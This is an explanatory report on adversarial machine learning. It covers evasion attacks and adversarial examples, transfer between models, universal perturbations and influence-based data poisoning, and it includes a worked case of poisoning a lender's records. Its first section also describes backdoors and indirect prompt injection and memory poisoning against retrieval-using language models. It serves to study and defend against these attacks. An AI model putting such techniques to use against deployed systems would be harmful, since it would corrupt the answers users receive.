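# How Manipulated Inputs Bias the Outputs of Trained Models, and How Far the Effects Reach Deployed Systems

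## What counts as a manipulated input and as a biased output

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on software that learns from data, and of defences against them. It began with spam filters and network security. In 2004 researchers showed that altered messages could get past simple statistical spam filters, and in 2006 others corrupted the data from which a program learned to recognise computer worms. The field now includes image classifiers, speech recognition and the language models behind chatbots. Most of its experiments measure how often an attacker can make a model wrong. Fewer examine which wrong answer the model gives, though the consequences can differ greatly. A face scanner that fails at random is a nuisance, but one that reliably mistakes a particular stranger for the building manager lets an intruder in.

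### From training data to an answer

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's training stage from its deployment stage. In training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors on a set of examples. For an image classifier, each example is a picture with a label, such as "cat". In deployment, the parameters normally stay fixed, and the model turns new inputs into outputs.

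A trained model computes scores from its input, and the software uses them to choose the output. A classifier with ten possible labels computes ten scores for every picture, and the software reports the label with the highest score. A picture of a cat might score 70% for cat, 25% for dog and almost nothing for truck, but the user sees only "cat". A language model works in much the same way, except that it scores tens of thousands of possible next fragments of text. The software picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. An attacker who wants a different answer has to change the scores.

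### Where an outsider can interfere

One way to manipulate a model's inputs is to change the data it learns from, which is called a poisoning attack. The attacker may add examples, alter existing ones or attach wrong labels. Attackers can't always control the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malicious software, but antivirus programs then label it. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the owner can usually spot this because the standard accuracy figures fall. Poisoning aimed at a handful of chosen inputs is much harder to defend against.

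A backdoor is a behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In a 2017 demonstration called BadNets, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a single class. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. For this kind of backdoor, the attacker needs access to the system twice, first to corrupt the training data and later to put the trigger in the trained model's input.

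An input is manipulated if somebody changed it in order to change the model's output. A dirty camera lens may cause the same mistake as an attack, but the resulting image isn't manipulated in this sense. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input but not the model. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. It often looks unchanged to a person because the attacker can spread the alteration over thousands of pixels, whose tiny effects on the model's score add up.

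In newer systems, much of what a model reads comes from neither the training data nor the user, and attackers can manipulate this material too. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, includes internal and external knowledge stores in its diagram of a working AI system. Fetching documents from such stores, or from a web search, while the model composes an answer is called retrieval. Indirect prompt injection exploits retrieval by hiding instructions in the fetched material. The model receives the user's request and the fetched page as one stretch of text and cannot reliably tell instructions from material it should only read. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, notes in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, that the user may not be able to see the hidden text. Attackers can tamper with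 an AI agent's stored notes in the same way, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added this memory poisoning to the catalogue.

A planted page can bias a model's output with only a false claim and no hidden instructions. If the page is written so that a search will find it, the model may repeat the claim as it would one from any other source. This is easiest in a data void, a subject with few reliable sources.

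One of these attacks can turn into another over time. A false article that a chatbot retrieves today may end up in next year's training data, where it would count as data poisoning. This is quite likely in the system that Kiribuchi and colleagues describe, because they assume that operators keep adjusting the model on data collected while it runs.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's internals, including its parameters, while in a black-box attack the attacker sees at most its outputs. Many cases fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the general design but not the parameters. White-box experiments make a strong assumption about what the attacker knows, and researchers run them mainly to find out how bad the worst case is.

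Black-box attackers can develop an attack by querying the target system. If it returns scores, they can make a small change to the input, see how the score moves and adjust. If it returns only a label, they can still search by trial and error, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also prepare the attack on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and then use it on the real target. Transfer means that an attack prepared on a surrogate also works on the target.

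Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, give a small example of transfer. They altered photographs with a filter, a tiny grid of numbers that recomputes each pixel from its neighbours, and tuned the grid to make a classifier fail. A filter tuned on the network Inception achieved 86% of the success of a purpose-made filter on VGG, and 69% on ResNet. These percentages are relative to the purpose-made filter's success and are not the share of pictures that fooled each network.

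Success rates need careful reading in general. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the stated goal, so it depends on the goal. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's output on input *x*, and δ for the attacker's change. An untargeted attack succeeds when

*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*),

that is, when the answer changes at all. A targeted attack succeeds only when

*f*(*x* + δ) = *t*,

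where *t* is an answer the attacker picked beforehand. An attack could change the answer on nine pictures out of ten and produce the chosen answer on one. Even the untargeted definition has an oddity. Warnecke and Rieck count any change from the model's earlier prediction, so a picture that the model had wrong and now gets right would count as a success.

### Directed, concentrated and unequal error

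In everyday speech, "bias" means prejudice, or a leaning towards one side. In statistics, it means the gap between the average of an estimate and the true value. Bathroom scales that always read two kilos too heavy are biased in this sense, even though the error is the same for everyone. Neither sense fits an attacked classifier very well, because labels such as "dog" and "truck" have no average, and an attack can skew a model's answers without harming any social group. It is clearer to use a different term for each way that errors can be skewed.

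A directed error is a wrong output that the attacker chose in advance. For example, if someone puts stickers on a stop sign to make a car's camera system classify it as a speed limit sign, and the system does so, the error is directed.

Errors are concentrated when they fall mostly on a few wrong answers that the attacker did not choose. For example, an attacker might only want a stop sign to go unrecognised, but the system nearly always reports a speed limit sign. A table of outputs would look the same if the attacker had wanted the speed limit sign, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing the attacker's goal.

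Unequal error falls more heavily on one group of people or cases than on another. Suppose an attacked face recogniser fails on 30% of women and 5% of men, and the wrong names it gives are scattered across the whole database. Its errors are very unequal but not concentrated on particular names. An attacker may also try to cause unequal error on purpose. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning attacks aimed at an entire subpopulation, which the attacker selects by shared features.

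Published descriptions often don't distinguish between kinds of error, although evidence of one kind is not evidence of the others. For example, MITRE's entry on poisoned training data lists targeted errors and biased behaviour together without defining "biased".

### How to test for concentration

Suppose an untargeted attack makes a classifier with ten labels misclassify 1,000 pictures of cats. If the errors were spread evenly at random over the nine wrong labels, each label would receive about 111 of them, with a standard deviation of about 10 (√(1000 × 1/9 × 8/9) ≈ 9.9). If 600 of the errors are "dog", that count is almost 50 standard deviations above 111, which is too far to be explained by chance.

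Untargeted attacks can concentrate a model's errors in a few wrong classes. *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports the wrong labels that one such attack produced for handwritten digits, which also come in ten classes. Of the misread 4s, 53.5% became 9s. Of the misread 1s, none became 9s and 33% became 7s. With 1,000 classes, the errors can depart even further from an even spread. Warnecke and Rieck attacked a ResNet classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, where an even spread would give each class 0.1% of the errors. With a faint alteration, 39.1% of the successful attacks produced the label "window screen". With a stronger one, the most common wrong label was "swing", at 20.1%, followed by "mountain bike" at 10.4%. The researchers had tuned the filter only to push the model off its original answer,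 not towards any particular class.

But an even spread is the wrong baseline, because even a decent classifier's mistakes are uneven. It confuses cats with dogs far more often than with trucks, because cats and dogs look alike, so an attack that merely makes the model worse will cause it to label many cats as dogs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) reports that untargeted attacks on cat pictures tend to produce "dog", and offers the hypothesis that this is because the classes are similar. Ozbulak, Van Messem and Pintor (2021) measured a related effect in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. Among adversarial examples that transferred from one model to another, 71% received a label that was already among the model's top five for the original picture. Labels drawn at random from 1,000 would be in the top five about 0.5% of the time.

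So the test needs two better baselines, the model's errors on clean pictures of the same class and its errors on pictures with random noise of the same size as the attacker's change. The second baseline separates the effect of a chosen change from the effect of any change. The comparison should use shares of errors rather than counts, since an attack produces more errors in total.

In an invented example, "dog" makes up 60% of a model's errors on cats under attack. If it also makes up 55% of the clean errors and 58% of the errors under noise, the attack has made the model wrong more often but has hardly changed how often its errors are "dog". If those shares are instead 12% for clean errors and 15% under noise, the attack has shifted the errors toward "dog", and that shift needs explaining. Sample size also matters. The gap between 55% and 60% is a little over two standard errors when each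 set holds 1,000 errors, but less than one when the clean set holds only 100. Collecting 1,000 clean errors from a model that is right on 95% of cat pictures takes 20,000 pictures.

Published work tends to be thin on noise baselines, and the window screen result shows why they are needed. "Window screen" can hardly have been the runner-up label for 39% of a varied set of photographs, so promotion of a near miss probably does not explain the result. Other common wrong labels at that strength included "spider web" and "harp", both made of fine lines, which suggests that the filter leaves a fine texture the model classifies as mesh. Warnecke and Rieck compared random noise with a simpler version of their attack, built on a standard edge-detecting filter. Noise succeeded more often on one network, equally often on another and slightly less often on the third, but they gave no breakdown of the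 wrong labels it produced, so the comparison does not show whether plain noise would also lead to mesh-like labels. They also warn that the match is imperfect, because noise alters every pixel while the edge filter alters only a small part of the picture.

The same caution applies to the other kinds of error. If "dog" accounts for 55% of a model's ordinary mistakes on cats, an attacker who aims for "dog" will seem skilful even with little skill. If a recogniser under attack fails three times as often on one group as on others, the first thing to check is how often it failed on that group before the attack.

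### The ladder of claims

Showing that an attack can tilt a model in an experiment is a long way from showing that anyone received a tilted answer. Claims about manipulated models come at four levels, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The attack is possible in a laboratory, on a model the researchers control.
2. It works on a product, meaning a system that people actually use, with whatever filters and defences the company has added.
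3. Real attackers have attempted it.
4. It changed what users were told.

MITRE grades the attacks in ATLAS on a similar scale. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets defenders sort the catalogue by these grades. In the July 2026 edition, MITRE grades evasion, the poisoning of training data, and altering an input by hand through trial and error as "Realized". It grades transfer from a surrogate and indirect prompt injection as only "Demonstrated". By these grades, attackers have not used all the methods that are common in the research literature.

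MITRE's scale stops at the third level, "Realized", which means that someone used the technique, whatever the system then told its users. A higher level does not always include the lower ones, since a real attacker can attempt something that fails. The fourth level is the hardest to establish because it requires some idea of what the system would have answered without the attack. For example, a chatbot that repeats a false claim may have picked it up from a planted page or from an honest mistake on an ordinary one.

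## Why a small change to an input moves a prediction in a chosen direction

Attacks on trained models work largely because many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a score if they all move the score in the same direction. This is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each feature of the input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For a picture, the features are the brightness values of the pixels.

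### The linear case

Suppose a linear model computes the score

*s*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

and answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it isn't. An attacker may change each feature by at most ε. A change δ moves the score by

*w*·δ = *w*₁δ₁ + … + *w*ₙδₙ,

and each term is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as *w*ᵢ. So the best attack adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. This raises the score by

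ε(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|),

and reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount.

Suppose a linear model has 1,000 features with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and each feature can change by ε = 0.1. Each change then moves the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. An attack chooses the direction of every change so that all the contributions have the same sign, which moves the score by 1.0. If a coin flip decides each direction instead, most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. The attack's shift is about 32 times that standard deviation, and random noise could match it only if all 1,000 changes happened to go in the direction the attack would choose.

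That factor of 32 is the square root of 1,000, and it grows with the number of features. In the table, the weights stay at 0.01 and ε stays at 0.1.

| Features | Shift under attack | Typical shift under noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 32 |
| 3,072 (a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels) | 3.1 | 0.06 | 55 |
| 150,528 (a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels) | 151 | 0.39 | 388 |

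Models with more features usually have smaller weights, so real shifts would not grow this fast. The ratio does not depend on the size of the weights, as long as they are all equally large. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, the ratio is smaller, because fewer contributions cancel each other out under random noise.

Noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, and it changes the answer mainly on pictures already close to the line between cat and dog. The attack moves every picture's score by the same amount in the direction the attacker picked, so the resulting error is systematic.

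Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this result and tested it on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of attacked ones, with ε set to a quarter of the full brightness range. A neural network trained on noisy digits still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, about the same as the 89% without that training. Training on attacked digits, called adversarial training, cut the error to 18%.

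### From weights to gradients

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, because the input passes through many layers that bend and recombine it. For a small enough change, though, the network behaves almost like a linear model:

*s*(*x* + δ) ≈ *s*(*x*) + ∇*s*(*x*)·δ.

The gradient ∇*s*(*x*) gives how fast the score rises as each pixel gets brighter. It takes the place of *w*, but it differs from picture to picture. Computing it takes little computation, because the procedure that training uses to adjust the parameters also yields the gradient for the pixels. A white-box attacker can therefore work out whether to brighten or darken each pixel. A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient from queries or use the gradient of a surrogate model.

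Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack. Training works by reducing a loss *J*, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Their attack raises the loss instead:

δ = ε · sign(∇*J*).

Shifting each pixel of one ImageNet photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, changed the GoogLeNet network's classification.

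One large step can fail to move the prediction as intended, because the gradient at the starting picture is a reliable guide only for small changes. Most experiments now use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one and trims the total change whenever it exceeds the budget.

### Why an attack with no target still has a likely destination

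An untargeted attack seeks the change within the budget that makes *J*(*x* + δ, *y*) as large as possible, where *y* is the correct label. A targeted attack seeks the change that makes *J*(*x* + δ, *t*) as small as possible, where *t* is the label the attacker wants. A targeted attack is harder because the score for *t* must exceed every other score.

A decision boundary is the set of inputs where two labels tie for the highest score. Write *z* for the scores of the different labels. The distance from a picture to its boundary with label *k* is roughly

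(*z*ᵧ − *z*ₖ) / ‖∇*z*ᵧ − ∇*z*ₖ‖,

the correct label's lead divided by the fastest rate at which a change can shrink it. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 1 point and "truck" by 4, and one unit of change can shrink those leads by 2 and 3 points. The dog boundary is then 0.5 units away and the truck boundary 1.3. An attacker with a budget of one unit can get "dog" but not "truck", whatever the attacker would prefer. The runner-up isn't always the nearest label, however. If one unit of change could shrink the lead over "truck" by 10 points, the truck boundary would be only 0.4 units away.

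Most untargeted attacks don't search for the nearest boundary and simply raise the loss, but this has much the same effect. For the standard loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, the gradient works out as

∇*J* = Σ *p*ₖ(∇*z*ₖ − ∇*z*ᵧ), summed over the wrong labels *k*.

Each wrong label influences an untargeted attack in proportion to the probability *p*ₖ that the model already gives it. If a picture scores 70% for cat and 25% for dog, "dog" has 25 of the 30 percentage points that belong to wrong labels, or 83% of the weight. The first step will usually raise the probability of "dog", which gives it more weight in the next. So the attack moves the prediction toward "dog" even though the attacker didn't choose that label, and errors concentrate there. This fits the finding of Ozbulak and colleagues that transferred examples mostly received a label that was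 already among the model's top five. An attacker who would accept the nearest wrong label can therefore get a nearly directed error from an untargeted attack.

### One pattern for many inputs

In a linear model, the best attack lowers every picture's score with the same pattern of pluses and minuses. Against a network, one pattern also often works on many pictures, even though the network's gradient changes from picture to picture.

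Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built single patterns that each change a network's label for most pictures. To build a pattern, they went through 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Whenever the pattern did not yet change a photograph's label, they made the smallest addition to it that would, then trimmed the pattern to keep it faint. The finished patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 other photographs, depending on which of six networks they attacked. In a comparison on one network, a universal pattern changed 85% of the labels and random noise of the same overall size changed 10%.

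A single pattern can change the labels of many pictures because the smallest changes that move pictures across the model's decision boundary point in similar directions. If these directions were unrelated, the pattern would have to be at least ten times larger, about the size at which random noise becomes effective. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the directions for many pictures and found that combinations of a small number of them accounted for most of the rest. Even a random mixture of the 100 most common directions changed 38% of labels.

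Although the procedure did not target a particular label, the patterns made the network assign most pictures to a few "dominant labels". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from almost anywhere. This fits an earlier observation by Goodfellow and colleagues, who fed pure noise to a network trained on small photographs and found that half of its confident answers were "frog". Similarity between classes also plays a part. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), which repeated the exercise on a smaller collection, again found dominant labels, but also many switches between related categories such as cat and dog.

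An attacker can also choose which label a universal pattern produces. In *Label Universal Targeted Attack* (2019), Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues looked for a single pattern that gives a whole class a chosen label with high probability without changing the labels of other classes. In the follow-up, *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021), they show a pattern that makes a network label ostriches as German shepherds but still recognise a jellyfish. The attacker can prepare such a pattern before seeing any of the pictures it will be used on.

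### Why an attack on one model works on another

Universal patterns also work on networks other than the one they were computed on. The pattern Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on VGG-19 changed 78% of that network's labels and at least 53% of the labels on each of five other networks.

The linear example shows why an attack can transfer between models that aren't very similar. Suppose the attacker copies the signs of a surrogate's weights, and they match the target's on only 600 of the 1,000 features. The 600 matching features raise the target's score by 0.6 and the other 400 lower it by 0.4, a net shift of 0.2. That is a fifth of what a perfect attack would achieve, but still six times the typical effect of noise. So transfer requires only that the gradients of separately trained models agree somewhat more than they would by chance. Researchers disagree about what causes this similarity.

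Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks trained in the usual ways all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. If so, an input altered to fool one model should also fool another, and both should give it the same wrong label. They altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave them to two simpler models. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern, the figure was 54.3%. Choosing evenly among the nine wrong labels would produce a match 11% of the time.

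These numbers lack a clean baseline because Goodfellow and colleagues did not report how often the models shared a wrong label without an attack. They also acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain all of the shared mistakes. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports that attacks prepared on neural networks also transfer to classifiers that use hand-designed features, so whatever the models have in common is not limited to neural networks.

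**High-dimensional geometry.** Another family of explanations starts from the number of pixels. In a space with thousands of dimensions, every wrong label could have a region close to a given picture. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested a version of this idea. For each label, they generated images by adjusting random noise until a network assigned it that label with more than 90% confidence. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, where each picture consists of 3,072 numbers. The generated images for one label spread over about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of one class spread over 10 to 20. A region that nearly fills the space passes close to every picture. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attack better, as this account predicts.

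But the sampling method may have created part of that correlation. If a slight change to noise is enough to make a network classify it as a cat, the collected samples are still mostly noise, and noise spreads over every dimension. One of Salvatore and colleagues' own checks also suggests this. With CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, a caption of random letters gave a region with about as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom".

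We also can't predict much from the geometry about whether an attack on one network will work on another. Two networks could each have a cat region close to a given picture of a dog, but in different directions, in which case an attack on one would fail on the other. We also can't predict which wrong label will appear, since every label has a region close to the picture.

**Predictive features that people don't use.** Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks exploit real patterns in the data. They call a feature *f* useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average, where *y* is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A useful feature is non-robust if a small change to the input can remove or reverse that correlation. Training favors any feature that improves predictions,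 including ones that people can't see.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment on CIFAR-10 training pictures. The researchers altered each picture slightly so that a standard network gave it a wrong label, then relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the new collection looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". The researchers trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels. If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have scored about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. It scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were picked at random. When every picture in a class was given the same wrong label, so that the visible content taught the wrong answer, it still scored 43.7%.

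On this account, an attack should transfer between two models to the extent that they learned the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled collection they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned the most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs is a small sample, but few other tests of transfer check such a specific prediction.

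The features account doesn't cover every attack. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't transfer and from which a new network learns almost nothing. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common such cases are in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They attacked one network and tested the resulting examples on four others that differed only in their random starting parameters. If an example barely affected the other four, they counted it as a "bug" of the attacked network. With changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range, 64% of the successful attacks were bugs by their loosest threshold. At 3/255 the share was 40%, and at 8/255 it was 0.2%. So tiny changes mostly exploit flaws in one particular network, while larger ones mostly manipulate features that the other networks also use. All five networks had the same design,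 however, so these figures probably overstate how much would transfer to a different kind of network.

The word "features" may also be too strong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features become largely useless to models trained by methods other than standard classification. They may therefore be shortcuts for one kind of training more than general properties of the pictures. Akhtar and colleagues dispute the claim that people can't understand these features, because the patterns they produced for whole classes contain recognisable shapes from the target label.

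**Features that share neurons.** The most recent account concerns how networks store what they have learned. A network can represent more features than it has internal dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Reading off one feature then picks up a little of the others:

reading of feature *j* = *a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ(*v*ⱼ·*v*ᵢ), summed over the other features *i*,

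where *a* is a feature's strength and *v* its direction. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the overlap does little harm. An attacker can activate many overlapping features slightly, and the small amounts add up just as they did in the linear example.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) tested this in small artificial networks, where the best attack could be calculated from the overlaps. PGD's attacks pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When each class had a direction to itself, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

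If superposition explains these attacks, they should transfer between networks that arrange their features alike. The arrangement depends on which features tend to occur together in the training data. When the features were unrelated, separately trained networks arranged them differently and 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 33% when features occurred in pairs, and to 98% when the data determined the whole arrangement.

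Evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps in an image classifier's last layer to predict how an attack would affect the scores of bystander classes, meaning classes other than the original and new labels. When they squeezed ten classes into two dimensions, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89, but that classifier was right on only 59% of ordinary pictures. With ten dimensions, the correlation dropped to 0.16. Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, raised it to 0.79 without forcing the classes into fewer dimensions, so the effect isn't confined to artificial designs. In their review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Arora et al. (2026) caution that these are correlations with the last layer's overlaps, and that the study did not test features recovered from inside the network.

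Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could show only that adversarial training was associated with less superposition, which they had to estimate indirectly. They acknowledge that they can't say how much of the vulnerability superposition explains.

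### What recent transfer tests add

These accounts are partly compatible. Superposition could explain why a useful feature is easy to disturb, and near-linearity explains why small disturbances add up. The evidence best supports the idea that attacks transfer from one model to another because the models learned similar things from similar data and so share weak directions. The most direct evidence comes from the artificial networks of Stevinson and colleagues, in which the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the structure of the data changed while the network design stayed the same.

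Studies of realistic models agree that similarity between the surrogate and the target matters, but the kind of similarity that matters varies. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that success depended more on the pairing of surrogate and target than on either one alone. Sharing the same underlying network mattered more for one attack method, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another.

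*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks prepared on ordinary networks tend to work only on closely related networks, such as a larger version of the same design. Attacks prepared on adversarially trained networks transferred much more widely. This fits the finding by Crawford and colleagues that adversarial training protects a network against attacks that exploit bugs specific to that network. An attack that still succeeds has to manipulate features that other models are more likely to use. Publishing a well-defended model may therefore give attackers a better surrogate.

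Whether a change transfers from one model to another also depends on where the attacker makes it. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that changes to the input can transfer, while changes made directly to a model's internal activations don't unless the two models' internal geometries are closely aligned. Two models can represent the same picture in different internal coordinates. For the simple case where one network's internal arrangement is a rotated copy of another's, Stevinson and colleagues proved that the best change to the input is identical for both.

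Failed transfer is therefore hard to interpret. An attack may fail against a commercial system because the model is robust or because the attacker picked a poor surrogate. The deepfake study includes the same caveat about its own low transfer rates. Even a successful transfer may not produce the label the attacker wanted, since the input can cross a different decision boundary in the target model than in the surrogate. An attacker who needs a specific wrong answer therefore needs a surrogate that matches the target more closely than one who will accept any wrong answer.

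## Why a few altered training examples shift a trained model

A poisoning attacker can change a model's parameters only indirectly, by supplying examples that the training algorithm fits along with everyone else's. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

choose *P* to maximise *A*(θ̂), where θ̂ is the θ that minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *P*, θ).

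*D* is the clean training data, *P* the attacker's examples, θ the model's parameters and *L* the training loss. The training algorithm solves the inner problem as usual to get the fitted parameters θ̂. *A* measures how well the fitted model meets the attacker's goal, usually on clean inputs that the attacker did not supply. Solans and colleagues chose an *A* that rises when the model refuses more members of one group and approves more members of another, and they aimed to raise it without much loss of overall accuracy.

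Trying every possible *P* would mean retraining the model each time. Instead, the attacker can calculate how θ̂ would move if one poisoned example changed slightly, and adjust the example step by step. Solans and colleagues recommend starting from an ordinary example with its label flipped. If the model already classifies the starting example correctly, changing it slightly has almost no effect on θ̂, and the search may make no progress. An attacker who can't see the real model can run the same search on a surrogate trained on similar data.

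### The influence of one example

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated what a single training example does to a model without retraining it. They borrowed the method from robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are wrong. If a training set of *n* examples gains one more example *z*, the loss on a test case *t* changes by about

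−(1/*n*) ∇*L*(*t*) · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).

The gradients are now taken with respect to the parameters, not the pixels. ∇*L*(*z*) is large when the model fits *z* badly, so a surprising example shifts the parameters more than a typical one. *H* is the curvature of the average loss, or how steeply the loss on the whole training set rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other examples. When few examples depend on a parameter, the curvature is low, and dividing by it makes the effect of *z* on that parameter large. ∇*L*(*t*) converts the shift in the parameters into an effect on the test case.

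Koh and Liang used the formula to attack a large pretrained network in which they had retrained only the last layer, on 1,800 pictures, to tell dogs from fish. They altered training pictures so slightly that the pixel values, once rounded for storage in an image file, stayed the same. Altering one training picture flipped the prediction on 57% of 591 test pictures, each attacked separately. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. The attack tended to move the altered picture in a direction in which the other training pictures varied little, where the formula predicts that the model shifts easily.

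The formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which is usually untrue of neural networks. It still worked fairly well on a small network that had not finished training (predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.86), but it is less dependable for language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether those sentences received high influence scores. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact. The formula is therefore a good explanation of why some examples matter more than others, but it can't reliably trace a chatbot's answer back to specific training examples.

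### Four kinds of poisoning

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) classify poisoning attacks by which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong and which inputs the attacker wants it to keep handling correctly. They call the rise in error rate on the first group "target damage" and the rise on all other inputs "collateral damage."

| Type of poisoning | Inputs that go wrong | Error it produces |
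|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Any | Lower accuracy overall |
| Subpopulation | Ordinary inputs from one group | Unequal error, which is also directed if the attacker picks the wrong answer |
| Single-target | One input, or a handful, known in advance | An isolated error, directed if the attacker picks the answer |
| Backdoor | Any input with the trigger | Directed error, with normal answers to everything else |

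Subpopulation poisoning makes a model misclassify one group of similar inputs and, unlike a backdoor, needs no trigger. In the simplest version from Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker adds training examples that resemble the group and all have the same wrong label. With 126 added examples, they produced a 74% error rate on one cluster of similar pictures in CIFAR-10, while accuracy on other pictures stayed close to that of a model trained on clean data.

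### A lender and 20 false records

A hypothetical lender approves every applicant from a group if its records show that at least 65% of the group's borrowers repaid. Of its 10,000 records, 200 are for group B borrowers, of whom 140 (70%) repaid, so the lender approves group B. An attacker then adds 20 false records of group B borrowers who defaulted. These make up 0.2% of the data, but they lower the group's repayment rate to 140/220, or 63.6%, so the lender rejects every applicant from group B.

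Because 70% of Group B would repay, switching from approving everyone in the group to refusing everyone cuts accuracy within it from 70% to 30%. Group B makes up 2% of applicants, so this 40-point drop lowers overall accuracy by 0.8 points.

If the attacker had spread the same 20 false defaults at random over all the borrowers, Group B would have received 0.4 of a record on average, and its rate would have stayed at about 69.9%. A larger group with a rate of 80% would have dropped to about 79.8%. No decision would have changed unless a group's rate was already almost exactly at the 65% cutoff.

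The influence formula shows where the difference comes from. If the loss is half the squared error, a false default in a group with a 70% rate has a gradient of 0.7, and the curvature for each group's rate is simply that group's share of the data. For group B the share is 0.02, so one false default lowers the estimated rate by

0.7 / (10,000 × 0.02) = 0.0035,

or 0.35 percentage points. In a group with the other 9,800 records, the same false default would lower the rate by only 0.007 points. The attacker needs just 16 records to push group B below the line, but would need 754 to do the same to the larger group if it also started at 70%.

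Real data can be just as sparse. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. Each of those four records had 30 to 40 times as much influence on the prediction for a misclassified child as the next most influential record.

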